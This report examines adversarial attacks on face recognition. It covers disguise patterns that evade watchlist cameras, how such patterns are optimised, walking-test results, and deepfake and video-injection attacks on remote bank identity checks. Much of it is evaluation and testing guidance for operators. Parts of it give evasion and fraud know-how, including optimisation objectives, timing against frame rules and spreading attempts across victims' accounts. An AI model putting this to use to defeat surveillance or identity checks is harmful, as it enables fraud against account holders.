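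The study gives no rate for whole recordings. At 25 frames a second, a 60-second recording would have 1,500 frames, and ArcFace would name the wearer correctly in about 430 to 550 of them. The printed faces in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues had a similar frame-level rate and hid few of their wearers, so GaP might hide hardly anyone from ArcFace under a persistence rule. But the average could also be the same if ArcFace recognised three or four people in every frame and never recognised the others, and the patch would then hide most of its wearers completely. An evader looks safer against FaceNet, although even a 99.4% failure rate would leave about nine correct frames per recording.

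Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera whose model they could not examine. Their attack, DiPA, displays a pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth. They optimised the pattern on three surrogate models using the evasion objective given earlier. Five volunteers each tried five personal patterns five times, giving 125 trials per method. A trial succeeded if the camera failed to report the right person.

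The two versions of DiPA succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, and three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28%. One of the three was the mask pattern of Zolfi and colleagues, which had done far better in the corridor test. The new test displayed the pattern on a phone, which covers less of the face than a mask, so part of the drop may be due to the smaller coverage rather than the unknown model.

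The two DiPA versions differ in whether the calculation keeps the pattern smooth. Leonenkova and colleagues suggest that screens make smoothing less necessary, yet the smoothed version did better on the camera and on both online models they tried. They also report that a blank screen or random pattern did not prevent recognition, but give no figures. The 56% comes from only five people and could change considerably in a larger group. It is also a share of trials, and the researchers don't report how long each trial lasted or how many frames the camera analysed.

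Black-box results on digital images can look much stronger. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) used patches against models that find the same person across several cameras. Without access to the target model, they cut its mean average precision from 72% to 0.4%. This metric measures how highly the model ranks the right images. Printing can make black-box attacks much less effective. In an example from *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), printing raised the share of attacks a model resisted by 39.6 percentage points for a query-based attack and by 4 points for a white-box one. Those models read ballots, so the effect of printing may be larger or smaller for faces.

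Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with face paint. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, they searched for one pattern that would hide any wearer from any model. In simulated photographs, ten models averaged 26% accuracy against the best pattern. When the researchers painted it on 20 real people, accuracy was 80%, compared with 95% for a random pattern and 99.5% for bare faces. Models built on transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90%.

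Several participants nevertheless could not unlock their phones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a stricter threshold, so a smaller drop in similarity is enough to prevent a match. By the same reasoning, a watchlist camera with a high threshold would be easier to evade.

MITRE also ran its own attack on a commercial face identification service, which PromptRiskDB, a database of AI threats, dates to 2020. The team used a valid account to find out which people the service could identify, built a surrogate model from public data, and optimised a pattern to work under varied viewing conditions. When they placed a printed copy in front of the camera, the service reported the wrong identity they had chosen. MITRE gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the exercise shows that combining these steps can work, but not how reliably. It also shows that knowing who is enrolled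 helps an impersonator pick the easiest person to imitate.

### Knowledge that only video requires

Tong and colleagues' scheme covers the training data and architecture, which is enough for a single photograph. On video, the attacker must also handle the persistence rule, frame rate, camera positions and frame selection. There appears to be little published evidence on how much knowing these details helps, but their effect can be estimated.

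An evader who doesn't know how many frames a second the system analyses can't tell whether looking down at intervals will prevent identification. Suppose someone alternately faces the camera for one second and looks down for one second, and the system needs a clear view of the face in 7 of 10 consecutive frames. At 25 frames a second, each second facing the camera supplies 25 clear frames, which is more than enough. At 5 frames a second, ten consecutive frames span two seconds and include at most five clear ones, so the system does not identify the person.

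Camera positions determine the angles from which a pattern has to work. GaP's participants walked towards the lens, so the test does not show whether the pattern works against a camera mounted high on a side wall. A person can usually see a police van, but may overlook a small fixed camera filming them from another direction.

Frame selection matters most to an impersonator. If a terminal keeps only the sharpest frontal images, the attacker needs to prepare for only one angle. They may be able to learn this from a manual or by testing an identical terminal. The time a door takes to open also gives some indication of how many frames the terminal needs. In a remote check, the applicant knows which video they sent, but not which frames the bank's server kept.

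Hiding these details makes an attack harder to plan, but operators shouldn't count on them staying secret. An evader can also try to spoil every frame, which works under any of the rules if it succeeds.

### Whether an evader can tell that the attack worked

If someone wearing a disguise walks past a watchlist camera and sees no response, they have some evidence that the disguise worked, but not proof. A simple calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

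Suppose an evader believes there is an even chance that their disguise works perfectly. If it doesn't, the camera finds listed people 79% of the time, as NeoFace did at a threshold of 0.64, and officers stop everyone it finds. After one quiet walk, the chance that the disguise works is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21) = 83%

This assumes that they know they are on the list. If they think the chance is only 50%, a walk without an alert is much less informative, because a useless disguise would also produce one 60.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21). Their confidence that the disguise works rises only to 62%. More walks can't raise it above 67%, because someone who isn't listed will never trigger an alert.

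An attacker cannot test a disguise by sending an unlisted friend past the camera in it, because the friend would trigger no alert without it either. Testing at home on surrogate models is safer, but the face paint results show that simulations can greatly overstate an effect. Passing the camera without incident also does not rule out a later match, since police may search the recorded footage months afterward with different software.

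MITRE lists hiding a model's outputs as a way to make attacks harder to verify. At a watchlist camera, this may deter a fugitive who would be arrested if the disguise failed. But it doesn't weaken a pattern already optimised on surrogate models, and a person with less to lose can wear the pattern without knowing whether it works.

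## Testing whether an attack lasts through a whole recording

A watchlist camera gives someone trying to evade it almost no feedback, so most of the evidence about disguises comes from researchers' tests. Many of those tests used still photographs, but a pattern that works in one photograph may fail half a second later, when the camera records a slightly different picture of the same face.

### What changes between frames

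Suppose a man walks through a hall towards a camera 4 m above the floor. His eyes are 1.6 m above the floor and he looks straight ahead. When he is 9 m away, the camera looks down on his face at an angle of about 15 degrees. By the time he is 4 m away, the angle has grown to 31 degrees and his face is twice as wide in the picture. On the way he passes under lamps that change the shadows on his face, and his head bobs with each step, which blurs some frames. Video compression then removes some of the fine detail that the camera recorded.

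The attacker doesn't control how lighting, pose and distance affect the image (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, *Accessorize to a Crime*, 2016). Printers also change a pattern's colours, and a flat patch may work from only one view (Wang, Yao and colleagues, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, 2022). A phone held near the mouth, like the one Leonenkova and colleagues used, also moves independently of the face.

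The finer the pattern, the less movement it tolerates. Take alternating light and dark stripes, each w pixels wide, and suppose they end up s pixels to one side of where the attacker expected them. For shifts no larger than one stripe, the correlation between the expected pattern and the actual one is

1 − 2s/w

Shifting a pattern of 20-pixel-wide stripes by one pixel leaves a correlation of 0.9 with the original, but the same shift swaps light and dark in one-pixel stripes, giving a correlation of −1. Alignment reduces such shifts but makes small errors that vary from frame to frame. It also can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so stripes that are two pixels wide at 4 m may blur together at 9 m.

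Attack designers therefore penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The usual penalty in the survey by Wang and colleagues is total variation:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here pᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. If the values run from 0 to 1, each pixel in a one-pixel checkerboard adds about 1.41, and each pixel inside a plain area adds nothing. Borsukiewicz and colleagues excluded fine detail from their face paint more directly, by making every stripe at least a sixteenth as wide as the image. They did this mainly so that people could paint the design.

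### Fitting one pattern to many views

The printed eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues were an early sign that a worn pattern could survive some of this variation. Three of the researchers wore frames optimised with full knowledge of the model, and they evaded recognition at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. A white man passed as a particular white woman, and a South Asian woman as a Middle Eastern man, 88% of the time, but a Middle Eastern man passed as a particular white man only 16% of the time.

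The models in those tests chose among only 10 or 143 people, and an evader succeeded by being mistaken for any of the others. Three wearers are also too few to show how well such glasses would work for anyone else. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), by the same researchers, reported frames that were more robust than earlier designs.

Optimising a pattern over randomly altered images, the standard method, helps it last. For an evader, this means finding the pattern p with the lowest expected similarity over random transformations t:

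minimise E[cos(F(t(A(x, p))), F(r))]

As before, A(x, p) is the wearer's face with the pattern on it, and r is a reference photograph of the wearer. Typical transformations rotate the image by up to 15 degrees, brighten or darken it by up to a quarter, and change its size. The average can be low even if the attack fails completely at one angle, and that one failure is enough for an any-match rule to identify the wearer.

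When someone turns their head, their nose hides part of a cheek, the far side of their glasses looks narrower, and the light falls differently. Rotating and stretching a flat picture doesn't reproduce these changes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) simulated them in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*. Their software builds a three-dimensional face from one photograph, adds patterned glasses, and renders it from different angles and in different light. Their attack, Face3DAdv, optimises the pattern over these views, concentrating on those where it currently works worst.

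They simulated 200 people, turning or tilting each head by up to 15 degrees and moving the light by up to 60 degrees, which produced 37,600 test images. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded on one of their two photo collections. The attacker knew the ArcFace model, and the last column shows how well the same patterns transferred to CosFace, a model the attacker had not used.

| How the pattern was made | Head tilted | Head turned | Light moved | All three | All three, unseen model |
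|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one unaltered image | 76% | 90% | 95% | 48% | 3% |
| On flat transformations | 87% | Over 99% | 99% | 74% | 7% |
| On 3D views | 94% | Over 99% | 99% | 81% | 8% |
| With an image generator | 86% | 99% | 99% | 69% | 15% |
| With a generator, on 3D views | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 84% | 20% |

The pattern fitted to one image worked well when only the light moved, but it failed more than half the time when all the conditions changed at once. A test that changes one condition at a time therefore overstates how long such an attack will last. The 3D views helped mainly against the known model. Against the unseen model, they raised the success rate only from 7% to 8%. Most of the improvement there came from the image generator, which an older attack already used.

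A test that uses only flat transformations can miss an attack's weakness to 3D changes. When Yang and colleagues rotated and skewed flat images, a pattern optimised on flat transformations fooled the model it was designed for 99% of the time. When they applied the 3D changes together, the same method succeeded 60% of the time on one photo collection and 32% on the other.

Harder conditions can help an attacker who is trying to evade recognition. Glasses designed on ArcFace with flat transformations evaded CosFace 74% of the time when the head turned, and 90% when all three conditions changed. This is probably because a turned, unevenly lit face is harder for the model to match even without glasses. Without a bare-face control, a tester would attribute all of those failures to the glasses.

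Five volunteers then wore 3D-printed versions of the glasses and tried to reproduce the simulated conditions. Against CosFace, Face3DAdv succeeded 65% to 72% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 42% to 58% for the older generator-based attack. Face3DAdv had also done better in simulation. But in simulation, glasses designed using CosFace itself succeeded 87% to 99% of the time. If the researchers also used CosFace to design the volunteers' glasses, the simulated success rates were considerably too high.

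The face-paint simulation by Borsukiewicz and colleagues also exaggerated the effect, but it generally ranked the patterns and models in the same order as their 1,120 photographs of real people. Simulation is therefore an easy way to choose which disguises to test on people, though its success rates shouldn't be used in a threat model.

The physical glasses also passed a commercial liveness check 86% of the time, against 5% for the older attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the 3D pattern, which hardly changes the apparent depth of the face. The high pass rate makes the attack more relevant to door terminals than to watchlist cameras, which rarely check for liveness. The 15-degree limit on head movement also suits a terminal better, since the man in the hall exceeds it once he comes within 9 m of the camera.

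### Attacks that change from frame to frame

A worn pattern stays the same throughout a recording, although the camera sees it from changing angles. An attacker who controls the video stream or shines a light on the scene can change the pattern from one frame to the next, but must also time the changes correctly.

Early work on this problem attacked video classifiers, which recognise actions or gestures. The studies described here did not test face recognition. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that analyses video in clips of 16 frames. An attacker who adds a repeating 16-frame sequence to a live stream doesn't know where each clip begins, so the model may receive frames 10 to 16 of the sequence followed by frames 1 to 9. Sequences designed without allowing for this offset worked much less well.

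Li and colleagues therefore optimised a sequence to work from any starting point. It made the model misclassify more than 80% of the clips that showed the targeted actions, while leaving most other actions unaffected. They also tried adding the same pattern to every frame, which removes the timing problem. To their surprise, this often worked, though not on every video.

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, made a video's colour flicker by adding one uniform tint to each frame. A 90-frame clip therefore needs only 270 numbers, three for each frame. A sequence of tints synchronised with the clip fooled the model in 93% of videos, and a slightly stronger sequence that needed no synchronisation fooled it in 83%. Pony and colleagues also demonstrated the attack in a real room with a coloured LED bulb.

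Most face recognition systems compute an embedding from each frame separately, so an attacker doesn't have to time the attack to match clip boundaries. Timing could still matter if the attacker uses a flickering lamp at a door terminal, because the terminal may keep only a few frames and the attacker doesn't know which.

Changes computed separately for each frame have another weakness, because the system can average neighbouring frames. If the changes in two successive frames are equally strong and have a correlation of ρ, the average keeps this fraction of their strength:

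√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Unrelated changes (ρ = 0) keep 71%, and over m frames they keep only 1/√m. Identical changes (ρ = 1) keep all of it.

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, found a much larger loss. They studied faint changes that people can add to their own videos to prevent AI video generators from imitating them. The task differs from face recognition but raises the same problem of making changes last from frame to frame. When they computed the changes separately for each frame, averaging or interpolating frames removed almost all the protection. The loss was far larger than the formula predicts, presumably because the protection depends on the exact pattern of the changes as well as their strength.

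Changes optimised over the whole of one 25-frame video protected it well, but most of the protection disappeared when Huang and colleagues cut the video to its last nine frames. Their own method uses several videos of the same person and bases each frame's change partly on the average of the earlier changes, so successive frames resemble each other.

Glasses or a mask carry the same pattern in every frame, so averaging frames doesn't remove it, just as averaging embeddings doesn't remove a constant shift. A test of a worn object should therefore concentrate on angles, distance and light, while a test of digitally altered video also needs to cover frame selection, averaging and cutting.

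### A gate test with 39 people

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive walking test of disguises. The researchers asked six product designers what they would wear to avoid recognition, without discussing what the software could do, and then tried 50 of the designers' 120 ideas on themselves. The ideas that worked all hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. A mask with a fake nose and mouth failed, which fits the weak results of the printed-face control masks in the earlier corridor experiment.

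The researchers turned the best ideas into seven disguises. Three were snoods, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face and printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The others were safety goggles, glasses with small lights, a hat that lit the face from above and a cap that cast moving colours on it. Some of these were weaker than the laboratory versions. The glasses, for example, had originally used ultraviolet light, but the wires and battery made that version impractical to wear.

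In a pilot, 14 people walked through a hall, along a corridor and up to a camera at face height, like one at an access gate. At the gate, both models recognised everyone who wore no disguise. They did much worse in the hall and corridor, where the cameras were higher and the corridor's lighting was uneven. Petrelli and colleagues used only the gate for the main test because recognition was best there, making it the hardest place for a disguise to work. Some disguises ranked differently in the main test than in the pilot. The lined snood was one of the most effective in the main test, but in the pilot's corridor one model recognised more than 70% of people wearing it.

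In the main test, 39 people approached the gate under 11 conditions: with a bare face, in each snood, in the goggles, and in each of the three electrical disguises switched off and then on. This gave 429 recordings. The software analysed two frames a second and detected a face about 18 times per recording when the participant was white and bare-faced. It compared each detected face with one photograph of each participant and identified the person in the recording as whoever matched most often.

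Petrelli and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the person matched in the most frames wins, even if that is fewer than half of them. For example, 5 of 11 frames is enough if nobody else is matched as often. An evader who spoils half of the frames may therefore still be identified, because the matches in those frames may be divided among several other people.

The first analysis, published as the 2023 evaluation, covered 54 combinations of face detector, recognition model and distance measure. In January 2024, the researchers ran the same recordings through newer models. The table shows the share identified among the 22 white participants, the largest group. The last two columns give results for QMagFace, one of the newer models, with a short list and a long one.

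| Worn at the gate | Best 2023 system | Best 2024 system | QMagFace, 39 people on the list | QMagFace, 3,000 faces added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Lit hat, switched on | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

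The best 2023 system identified 18% of white participants wearing the lined snood, and the best 2024 system identified 76%. A software update alone can therefore make a disguise much less effective. The lit hat was an exception, since even the best newer system did worse against it.

The 76% and the 62% for the lined snood come from the same model. The 76% uses whichever distance measure worked best for that disguise, while the last two columns use the same measure throughout. Choosing the best system for each disguise after testing overstates how well face recognition works, because a real operator must choose one system before knowing what people will wear. Many of the 2023 combinations identified nobody in some of the snoods.

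One of the 2023 figures is also too high for a different reason. The system that did best against the snood with blobs detected only six faces in all the white participants' recordings. It could have identified at most 6 of 22 people, or 27%, yet the published rate is 33%. The calculation must have left out recordings in which the system found no face. Those recordings are complete successes for an evader, so leaving them out understates how well the snood worked.

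The study didn't include a plain snood, so it can't show how much of the effect came from covering the face. Comparing the three patterns partly makes up for this. With the long list, QMagFace identified 68% of people in snoods with crosses and 20% of those in snoods with lines, so the pattern itself mattered.

### Why a longer list changed the result

When the researchers added 3,000 faces to the list, QMagFace's rate for the lined snood fell from 62% to 20%, but its rate for bare faces fell only from 100% to 95%. Each added face is another possible rival for first place. If each rival has a probability q of scoring higher than the wearer's own photograph, and the comparisons are independent, the wearer stays ahead of N rivals with probability

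(1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose q, the chance that any one rival outranks the correct person, is 0.001% for a bare face and 0.05% for a disguised one. With 38 rivals, the correct person comes first at least 98% of the time in both cases. With 3,000, the correct person comes first 97% of the time with a bare face but only 22% of the time with a disguised one, so testing against a short list of candidates can hide most of a disguise's effect.

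The formula also predicts that results will differ greatly between 1,000 and 3,000 rivals, but Petrelli and colleagues found no significant difference. Disguises affect some people much more than others, so those with the weakest scores may already have lost first place with 1,000 rivals. For some disguises, adding rivals improved the result slightly, because the new faces split the votes that had gone to one wrong person.

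A match with another listed person also triggers an alert, so the 20% rate doesn't mean that the other 80% would get past a police camera. A longer list can make the system choose the wrong name, but it doesn't change the wearer's similarity to their own photograph, so it can't push that score below the threshold.

Analysing 5 or 10 frames a second instead of 2 made no significant difference, probably because successive frames are so similar. That result applies to a vote over the whole recording, and a persistence rule could behave differently because the frame rate determines how long someone has to face the camera to satisfy it.

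### Small groups and differences by skin colour

The study divided its participants into 22 white people, 9 brown people from India and 8 black people from Nigeria. In a group of eight, one person changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The rates are imprecise even for the white group. A rate of 20% corresponds to about 4 of 20 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%.

With 3,000 faces added, QMagFace identified 20% of white, 75% of brown and 12% of black participants in the lined snood. In the goggles, the rates were much closer, at 24%, 11% and 12%. The lit hat was much less effective at hiding brown and black participants, with rates of 89% and 75%, compared with 24% for white participants. Strong light may wash out the features of a pale face while making those of a darker one easier to see.

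Petrelli and colleagues also conclude that the light made black participants easier to recognise. But the best 2023 systems identified 88% of them with a bare face and 75% with the hat switched on, a difference of one person. The light probably affected black participants less than white participants, but these figures are no evidence that it helped the software recognise them.

The groups also differed in ways other than skin colour. The white participants were mostly the researchers' colleagues, aged 23 to over 70, while the others were students aged 25 to 35. The added photographs may also have included more close lookalikes for one group than for another. The study gives good reason to test disguises on people with different skin tones, but it doesn't provide a reliable rate for each group.

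The study's regression analysis greatly overstates how certain the differences are. It gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷³ for the effect of the disguises, smaller than 429 yes-or-no results could produce. The calculation probably treated each frame as a separate observation, although frames of the same person aren't independent.

Results also varied widely between individuals. One white man was eight times harder to identify than the easiest white participant, even though he paused in front of the camera. Together, the systems tested mistook bare-faced white participants for one bearded Indian participant 55 times, and disguised white participants for him about 950 times. There were ten times as many disguised recordings, so the rate per recording rose by about 70%. If someone like him were on a watchlist, other people in disguise could repeatedly trigger alerts for him.

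### How to run a walking test

A recording-level test doesn't need a large laboratory, but the people running it have to settle several points before the first walk.

1. Use the real system's threshold and rule for combining frames, and define success in advance. For evasion at a watchlist camera, that normally means no alert for anyone on the list during the whole walk. For impersonation at a door, it means that the terminal accepts the person as the target within the permitted number of attempts.
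2. Record every participant with a bare face, with the disguise and with control disguises. A patterned mask needs a plain mask and a randomly patterned one as controls, and a lamp needs a recording with the light switched off. Vary the order, so that the disguise isn't always the last thing people wear.
3. Have participants walk the normal route at their normal pace, including any turns and the last few steps below the camera. Repeat the walks in different light. Keep the video exactly as the recognition software receives it, with the same compression and frame rate.
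4. Search a list as long as the operator's, using photographs of similar age and quality. Include people of the same sex, age range and skin colour as the participants, since they are the most likely rivals.
5. Run the recordings through the installed software and at least one current alternative. If participants consent, keep the recordings and repeat the analysis after each major update.
6. For every recording, report whether the system found no face, found a face but no match, matched the wrong person or matched the right one. Also report the longest run of matching frames, which shows how close an evader came to breaking a persistence rule.

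Petrelli and colleagues used only open-source software because they had promised participants that the videos would stay under the researchers' control. An operator can test its own proprietary software without sharing videos if it runs the software locally. The researchers also used a webcam-style camera because the surveillance cameras available to them supplied only compressed video. An operator whose software receives compressed video should include compression in the test.

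Even a carefully run test can give a misleading headline figure. The table lists warning signs and the direction in which each is likely to skew the result.

| Sign in a published test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Success is a share of frames | Evasion can look much more reliable than it is over a whole walk |
| No bare-face or plain-disguise control | The pattern gets credit for bad light, a turned head or simple covering |
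| The attacker optimised the pattern on the tested model | The attack looks stronger than it would against an unknown system |
| Everyone faces the camera directly | Impersonation looks more reliable, and evasion may look harder |
| The list contains only the participants | The software appears better at naming disguised people |
| The results leave out recordings with no detected face | Evasion looks less successful |
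| Only the best of many systems appears for each disguise | Recognition looks better than any one system could achieve |
| Very small p-values come from a few dozen people | The result looks more certain than it is |

The filmed walks of Kaznacheev and colleagues show the first two signs.

The number of participants limits what a test can establish. If the system identifies none of n people wearing a disguise, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the true rate is roughly

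3 / n

Even if the system identifies none of the 30 people in a test, it might still identify up to 10% of wearers. Showing that it identifies fewer than 5% takes about 60 people. Sixty walks by ten people are not enough, because if the software easily recognises one person's face, it may do so on all six of that person's walks.

The bare-face recordings also show how much of the evasion is due to the disguise. Suppose the system recognises 34 of 40 people with a bare face, and 14 of those 34 in a mask with a printed pattern. The mask then hides 20 of the 34 people the system could otherwise recognise, or 59%. Reporting that 26 of all 40 wearers escaped recognition, or 65%, would overstate the effect, because the system misses six of them even without the mask. If a plain mask hides 15 of the same 34, the printed pattern accounts for only five more.

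## Testing replaced and generated video in remote identity checks

In a remote identity check, the bank never sees the applicant in person, so a photograph that matches the identity document shows only that the applicant has a picture of the right person. Pictures of most people are easy to find online, so many banks also ask for video and run a liveness check on it. The Shanghai and Hangzhou fraudsters passed remote checks with false video, so a bank choosing a product needs to know which attacks testers tried on it and which they left out.

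### What liveness checks measure

Video shows how a face changes as it moves, which a printed photo can't imitate. In an active liveness check, the applicant must do something, such as turn their head or blink, and the system checks that the right movement follows. A passive check requires no action from the applicant. The system checks the video for signs of a fake, such as screen glare or paper texture.

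Sources define these terms differently. In ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of a planned international standard, "passive" also covers checks in which the system changes something, such as the camera's focus, and looks for the effect in the picture. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described a check of this kind at a 2026 conference. The phone displays random shapes, and the software looks for their reflections in the applicant's eyes, in the right order (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026).

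Unpredictable requests work well against recordings. Suppose a system asks for three different movements, chosen at random from six. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, so a fraudster's one prepared video has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the request. ISO/IEC gives more than a hundred possible sequences as an example of enough variety to stop attacks prepared in advance.

Face-swapping software removes most of that protection. It puts the victim's face on the fraudster's head while preserving the fraudster's expressions and movements (World Economic Forum, *Unmasking Cybercrime*, 2026). When the app asks for a turn to the left, the fraudster turns left and the victim's face turns too, so all 120 sequences are equally easy. The active check correctly detects a live person following instructions, but that person is the fraudster.

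Random requests still force the fraudster to generate the video live, with no chance to correct mistakes. ISO/IEC expects live fakes to contain more defects than prepared ones, and suggests asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face to expose them. How long this will help depends on how fast the software improves. Schuckers's laboratory found large differences between current apps. One produced a face that matched the target in every frame. Another produced a face that looked convincing at a glance, but it couldn't reproduce the person's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched the target.

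Schuckers also found that most of the fakes in public benchmark collections don't match the person they are supposed to show. A face matcher would reject those fakes anyway, so a detector's score on such a collection is a poor measure of how well it catches the fakes that could get someone into an account.

### How injection differs from presentation

A presentation attack has to look real when filmed by a working camera. If a fraudster plays a video on a tablet and films it with a phone, the phone also records the tablet's glare, edges and pixel grid, which a liveness model can learn to recognise.

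An injected video avoids this second filming. It may even be an ordinary recording of the real customer, stolen from an earlier session, which would show no signs of a screen or of generated video. But the fraudster has to hide that the video did not come from the phone's camera. Injection detection looks for signs of this, such as a simulated camera, an altered operating system or a video with an unexpected resolution. It can also compare the video with the phone's motion sensor readings, since a shaking picture from a phone that is lying still is suspicious.

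Chris Allgrove, the technical head of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, distinguishes three points at which injection happens:

1. In the camera feed, before the app receives it.
2. Inside the app or the device, after a real camera has recorded a real picture.
3. Between the app and the remote service that makes the decision.

Encryption between the app and the bank protects video only while it travels between them. According to ISO/IEC, an app can't confirm with certainty that its video comes from a trusted camera. If a fraudster replaces the video before the app encrypts it, the app will securely send the false video to the bank.

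Allgrove told the same conference that vendors also disagree about which of these points they are responsible for. Some consider the data no longer their responsibility once the app has processed it. A bank that buys its app from one company and its face matching from another could therefore find that neither has tested the connection between them. Allgrove notes in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026) that the identity document photo travels the same route and needs the same protection.

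A test result for a company's phone app doesn't apply to its web version, because a computer gives an attacker more ways to imitate a camera than a phone does, and a web page can usually check less about the device than an app can. Allgrove says that most attacks on phones target Android, though Apple devices are also vulnerable.

There is little reliable evidence of how common injection is. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites a market report that forecasts more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. Such forecasts come from the industry that sells the defences. They also count attempts, so they don't show how many attacks succeed.

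### The chance of passing every check

In one session, the false video has to match the face on the identity document, pass the liveness check and escape injection detection. Suppose a generated face matches in 90% of sessions, passes the liveness check in 20% and escapes injection detection in 10%. These figures are invented for illustration. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all three is

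0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.8%

If repeated attempts are independent too, the chance of at least one success is about 5% over three attempts (1 − 0.982³) and 30% over twenty (1 − 0.982²⁰). Even if a bank limits each customer to three attempts, the fraudster can make twenty by trying seven customers.

The checks may not be independent, because a high-quality fake is more likely to pass both the face match and the liveness check. The success rate would be 10% if every session that escaped injection detection also passed the other two checks, and zero if the liveness check rejected all of those sessions. The three separate rates don't show where in that range the true figure lies, so a buyer should ask what share of sessions passed all three checks.

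Repeated attempts are even less likely to be independent. An injection method that escapes detection once will probably do so again until the vendor updates the software. Suppose that 10% of fraudsters have a method the system never detects and the other 90% have one it always detects. A fraudster in the first group then has an 18% chance of success per attempt, 45% over three attempts and 98% over twenty, while the rest never succeed. Averaged over all fraudsters, the success rate after twenty attempts is just under 10%, compared with 30% under independence. But that average would rise if someone in the first group sold their method to the others.

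In 2025, MITRE published a case in its ATLAS catalogue in which researchers replaced a phone's camera feed with live face-swapped video and passed a mobile identity check as the victim (PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*). The scenario came from the red team (staff who attack systems to test them) at iProov, which sells protection against such attacks. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the team carried out the attack in a test environment. The case therefore shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed.

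### Which tests exist

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the testing and reporting of presentation attack detection. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies sign-in and identity products, uses a measure from that standard in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The European standards body CEN covers injection in CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), and the ISO/IEC draft builds on it.

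In the United States, NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4, set rules for services that verify identity. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compares commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) and is adding a deepfake track, RIVR-X.

| Test or rule | What testers attack | Number of attacks | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | A liveness check or a full system, in front of the camera | The laboratory or certification scheme decides | It depends on the scheme, because the standard sets no pass mark |
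| FIDO face verification, version 4.1 | A full system, in front of the camera | 2,100, of 14 kinds | The system accepted at most 7% of each kind and under 4% overall |
| CEN/TS 18099 | A system's defences against injection | Depends on the level | No successful attack was easy enough to count at that level |
| ISO/IEC 25456, first draft | The same | At least 10 or 15 kinds of false media and 2 or 3 injection methods | The same |
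| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Nothing, because it is a set of rules | None | The service follows the rules |
| RIVR liveness track | Active and passive liveness checks, in front of the camera | Several kinds, which DHS updates | The product met DHS's error limits |
| RIVR-X | Deepfake detectors | At least 1,000 images from each participating vendor | No pass mark, because the track is experimental |

CEN/TS 18099 excludes the testing of presentation attacks, and the ISO/IEC 30107 series excludes injection attacks, so passing a test under one does not show whether a system resists the attacks covered by the other.

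### How to read a presentation attack result

A vendor's statement that it "complies with ISO/IEC 30107-3" leaves out the most important information, the kinds of attack tested and the pass mark. FIDO alone uses two pass marks for the same measure, accepting a rate of up to 15% at its lower levels for device sign-in but no more than 7% for remote identity checks.

In FIDO's test for remote identity checks, a laboratory chooses 14 kinds of attack that take little expertise, and must tailor four of them to the product's technology. It makes one fake of each kind for each of 15 people and presents each fake ten times. FIDO added deepfake video in 2023, but the testers show it to the camera instead of injecting it. An attack succeeds if the full system, including the face matcher, accepts the fake.

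The ten presentations of one fake aren't independent. Suppose the system accepts one person's mask all ten times and never accepts the other 14 masks. The rate for that kind of attack is 10 out of 150, or 6.7%, so the system passes, although the attack works every time against one customer in 15. Even if the system rejects all 150 presentations, the upper limit for the share of vulnerable customers is about 20% under the 3/n rule from the previous section, because only 15 people took part.

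The pass mark also applies to a single transaction, and FIDO Alliance rules permit products to allow five. If an attack had a 7% chance of success per transaction, an attacker would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent transactions.

Published certificates give a single success rate for all kinds of attack. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists 0.00% for iProov's product and 1.76% for one from the Finnish company Candour. If testers made the full 2,100 attacks, 37 succeeded against Candour's product. At most ten successes are allowed for each kind of attack, so at least four kinds must have succeeded. A buyer would need the laboratory's report to find out which ones.

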